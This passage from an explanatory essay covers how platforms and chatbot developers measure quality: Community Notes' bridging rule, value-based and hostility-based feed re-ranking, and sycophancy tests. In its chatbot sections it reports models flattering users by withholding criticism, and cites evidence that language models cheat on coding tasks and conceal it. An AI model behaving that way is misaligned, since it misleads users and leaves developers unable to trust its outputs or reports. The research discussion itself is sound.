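A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant, so their product is the approval that comes from taking the same side. i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for these other terms. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. The basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

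Suppose raters form two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and 80% belong to the first. All raters are equally generous, and μ is 0.3. A note's helpfulness is then the midpoint of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.3, and its slant is half the difference between those averages.

| Note | Camp +1 | Camp −1 | Average of all raters | Helpfulness | Slant | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
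| Corrects a date | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| Mocks camp −1's candidate | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.45 | No |
| Rightly debunks a rumour camp −1 believes | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |
| Repeats a myth both camps believe | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 | Yes |

A majority vote would publish all four. The bridging rule stops the larger camp from publishing mockery, but it also blocks a true correction and publishes a myth both camps believe. Cross-group approval measures agreement, which often accompanies accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Cunningham and colleagues report that Twitter's researchers found bridging notes more helpful and better at correcting false information. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience also tended to be much higher quality.

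The system's caution makes it slow. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the software treats every new note as though it already had about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. The note that corrects a date would therefore have an estimated helpfulness of roughly 0.5 × n/(n + 9) after n real ratings, and would need about 36 ratings to reach 0.4. Truong and colleagues report that X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most people who would see the post had probably seen it.

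They also tested the core algorithm on simulated raters. When everyone rated everything and opinions weren't polarised, it left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With realistically patchy ratings, it left more than 40% unpublished under every condition they tried. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful, every note it published was unhelpful. The live system is probably harder to break, since *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists extra defences on X, including a check for groups of raters who act together.

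X also represents each person's viewpoint as a single number to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains. If that number mostly reflects where someone falls between left and right, a note that people in both parties like could still be unfair to a religious minority with members in each party.

### Re-ranking feeds by values and tone

Users could also choose the values a feed promotes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a tool that uses a language model to identify which of 19 values each post expresses, then ranks posts by the weight a user gives each value. In a 2025 experiment, 141 people compared X's ordering of posts from their own feeds with an ordering based on one value they had rated highly. The feeds were unlabeled, and participants identified the value-based one in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy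 was 89.7% for caring but no better than chance for interpersonal conformity (47.1%).

Another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. The new order was almost unrelated to X's (an average rank correlation of 0.06). These experiments show that people can recognise the feed they asked for, but they don't show whether that feed is good for them. The posts also came from feeds that X had already selected. A post that expresses concern for nature may still be false, so someone who spread falsehoods using the right vocabulary would rank well.

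Other researchers have chosen the criterion themselves. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

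After a week with hostile posts pushed down their feeds, people felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, though the margin of error runs from almost zero to about 4 degrees. People whose feeds contained more hostile posts felt 2.48 degrees colder. In surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

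Accounts conflict on whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduced engagement. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. ScienceBlog reports that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The loss was probably small, but it is too early to call it zero.

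*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, six-month experiment that began in September 2024. It randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Two of the rankings promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted toxic ones. Of the other three, one added news from credible sources, one showed posts that challenged political stereotypes, and one replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would like.

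| Outcome, all five rankings combined | Effect |
|---|---|
| Polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Reported experience of the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Wellbeing, news knowledge | No significant effect |

The fall in polarisation would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, but only two were individually significant, those of adding news and of promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones. The effect might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones and creators had no reason to adapt.

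The result for X counts against the idea that a company must already have found the feed that holds people longest. It also shows why time spent is hard to interpret, since people spent more time on X under rankings that, across the three platforms, left them slightly less happy with their experience. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says it doesn't know why time rose on X and fell elsewhere. It suggests that reading more news about the other side may simply be "kind of a downer". A company that judged these rankings by satisfaction alone would reject them, even if they were better by another standard.

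### Signals for chatbots

Chatbot developers can use several of the same ideas, but the most direct alternative to measuring approval is to test for the fault that approval hides. Li and colleagues do this by measuring how much less a model criticizes a story when it is the user's own rather than a stranger's.

A launch rule that limits withheld criticism would be easy to satisfy in the wrong way. Suppose outside judges blame the narrator in 60 of 100 stories.

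| Model | Blames the narrator as a stranger | Blames the narrator as the user | Criticism withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly candid | 60 | 57 | 5% |
| Flatters the user | 60 | 36 | 40% |
| Flatters everyone | 20 | 19 | 5% |
| Condemns nearly everyone | 100 | 95 | 5% |

The test catches only one of the three bad models. A company also has to compare the verdicts, story by story, with an outside standard such as the judges' decisions. Even then, a model may pass while treating a few users badly, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did. A good test therefore needs many different simulated users, including lonely, manic and dependent ones.

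Expert judgement can pick up faults that nobody thought to test for, as when some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But experts can read only a limited number of conversations. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a team that reads 500 has about a 39% chance of seeing it. Experts may also differ from the people most at risk, and a model trained on expert ratings would learn to impress experts.

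Delayed ratings give users time to find out whether an answer worked. Someone who praised a chatbot's tax advice in April may rate it lower if it leads to a fine in September. The evidence from 2026 suggests that delay helps less with personal advice. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people still found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and nothing had happened in that time to show them they were wrong.

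Outcome measures test the results of using a product instead of asking users about it. A developer can check whether people forecast a price more accurately after using the chatbot, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, or whether software written with its help runs. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment that measured how accurate people's beliefs were under different feed-ranking rules. Such outcomes are close to what a trustworthy product should improve, but they can be measured only where someone can establish the right answer. Models also learn to game these measures. Neth cites evidence that language models cheat on coding and problem-solving tasks and conceal it.

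### What the signals measure

Many of these signals measure what users like on reflection instead of what they like immediately. This is an improvement if people regret their quick reactions, but it doesn't show whether a company's product is honest.

| Signal | What a good score shows most directly |
|---|---|
| Item surveys, delayed ratings | People like it on reflection |
| Light negative feedback, "See less often" as an anchor | It doesn't annoy people enough to complain |
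| User controls, value sliders | People got what they asked for |
| Low hostility | The tone is calmer |
| Cross-group approval | People on both sides accept it |
| Quality scores from fact-checkers | It is accurate, as far as the checkers can tell |
| Sycophancy tests with an outside standard | The verdict is sound and doesn't depend on who is asking |
| Outcome measures | People ended up better informed or made better decisions |

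Only the last three measure honesty or competence at all directly. A survey could come closer by asking whether a post is accurate, but only if respondents know the answer.

The eight signals measure fairness only if the company breaks the results down by group. A chatbot that gives wrong medical information in 3% of answers overall might do so in 2% of answers in English and 12% in Somali. Cross-group approval protects people on either side of the divide it measures, but not necessarily anyone else. Milli and colleagues built a feed from stated preferences and found that what users say they like can be calmer than what they engage with but still partisan.

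### Using several imperfect signals

A company can combine signals by adding them up or by setting a limit on each. If it adds them up, a large gain in engagement can offset a loss of accuracy. With limits, it might refuse to launch any model that has an error rate above 3% in any language or withholds more than 10% of its criticism, and then choose the most popular of the models that pass. This fits NIST's view that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic.

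If accuracy takes effort that could go into popularity, the company will tend to end up just inside every limit, and some models will pass their tests by luck. Neth accepts that a set of proxies can help but objects that it may still omit something important that nobody can measure. For example, a company could limit errors in every language it tests and not notice that its chatbot is making teenagers less willing to apologise.

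Another approach is to change the proxy as the product changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest comparing features by how much value each would add for the resources it takes. Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, where value is x + y and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Suppose x is engagement and y is accuracy. A product with engagement of 4 and accuracy of 2 uses all its resources. A small gain in engagement would then take four times as many resources as the same gain in accuracy, because 2^4 is four times 2^2, so the company should shift effort to accuracy until both reach about 3.32. With many features, it would keep moving resources from the feature where they add the least value to the one where they add the most, and hold the others steady.

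Neth objects that this requires the measurements that proxies were meant to replace. The company would have to know the value of each feature at every stage, and hold constant some features it may not be able to observe. The mathematical guarantee also relies on a condition he rejects as too strong. He still accepts the broad lesson that replacing a proxy once it stops working can sometimes prevent harm. Facebook did roughly this when it stopped counting angry reactions.

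The least demanding rule is to stop optimizing a proxy such as engagement when the value it stands for seems to be falling, then look for a better proxy. A company needs to know only whether that value is rising or falling, not by how much. Neth considers the rule plausible but lists several ways it can go wrong. Value may fall from the start, in which case stopping limits the damage but produces no gain. Value may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a disaster or somebody else's attack. Finally, a company may have institutional reasons to continue.

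Product companies can separate the effects of a change from outside events better than governments can. A holdout group, which doesn't get the change, lives through the same elections and disasters as everyone else, so a difference between the groups points to the product. But the company still needs some measure of the goal to compare the groups on, and the effects may come late. If harm takes six months to show and a team raises the weight on predicted replies every month, it will have made six more increases before it sees the effect of the first.
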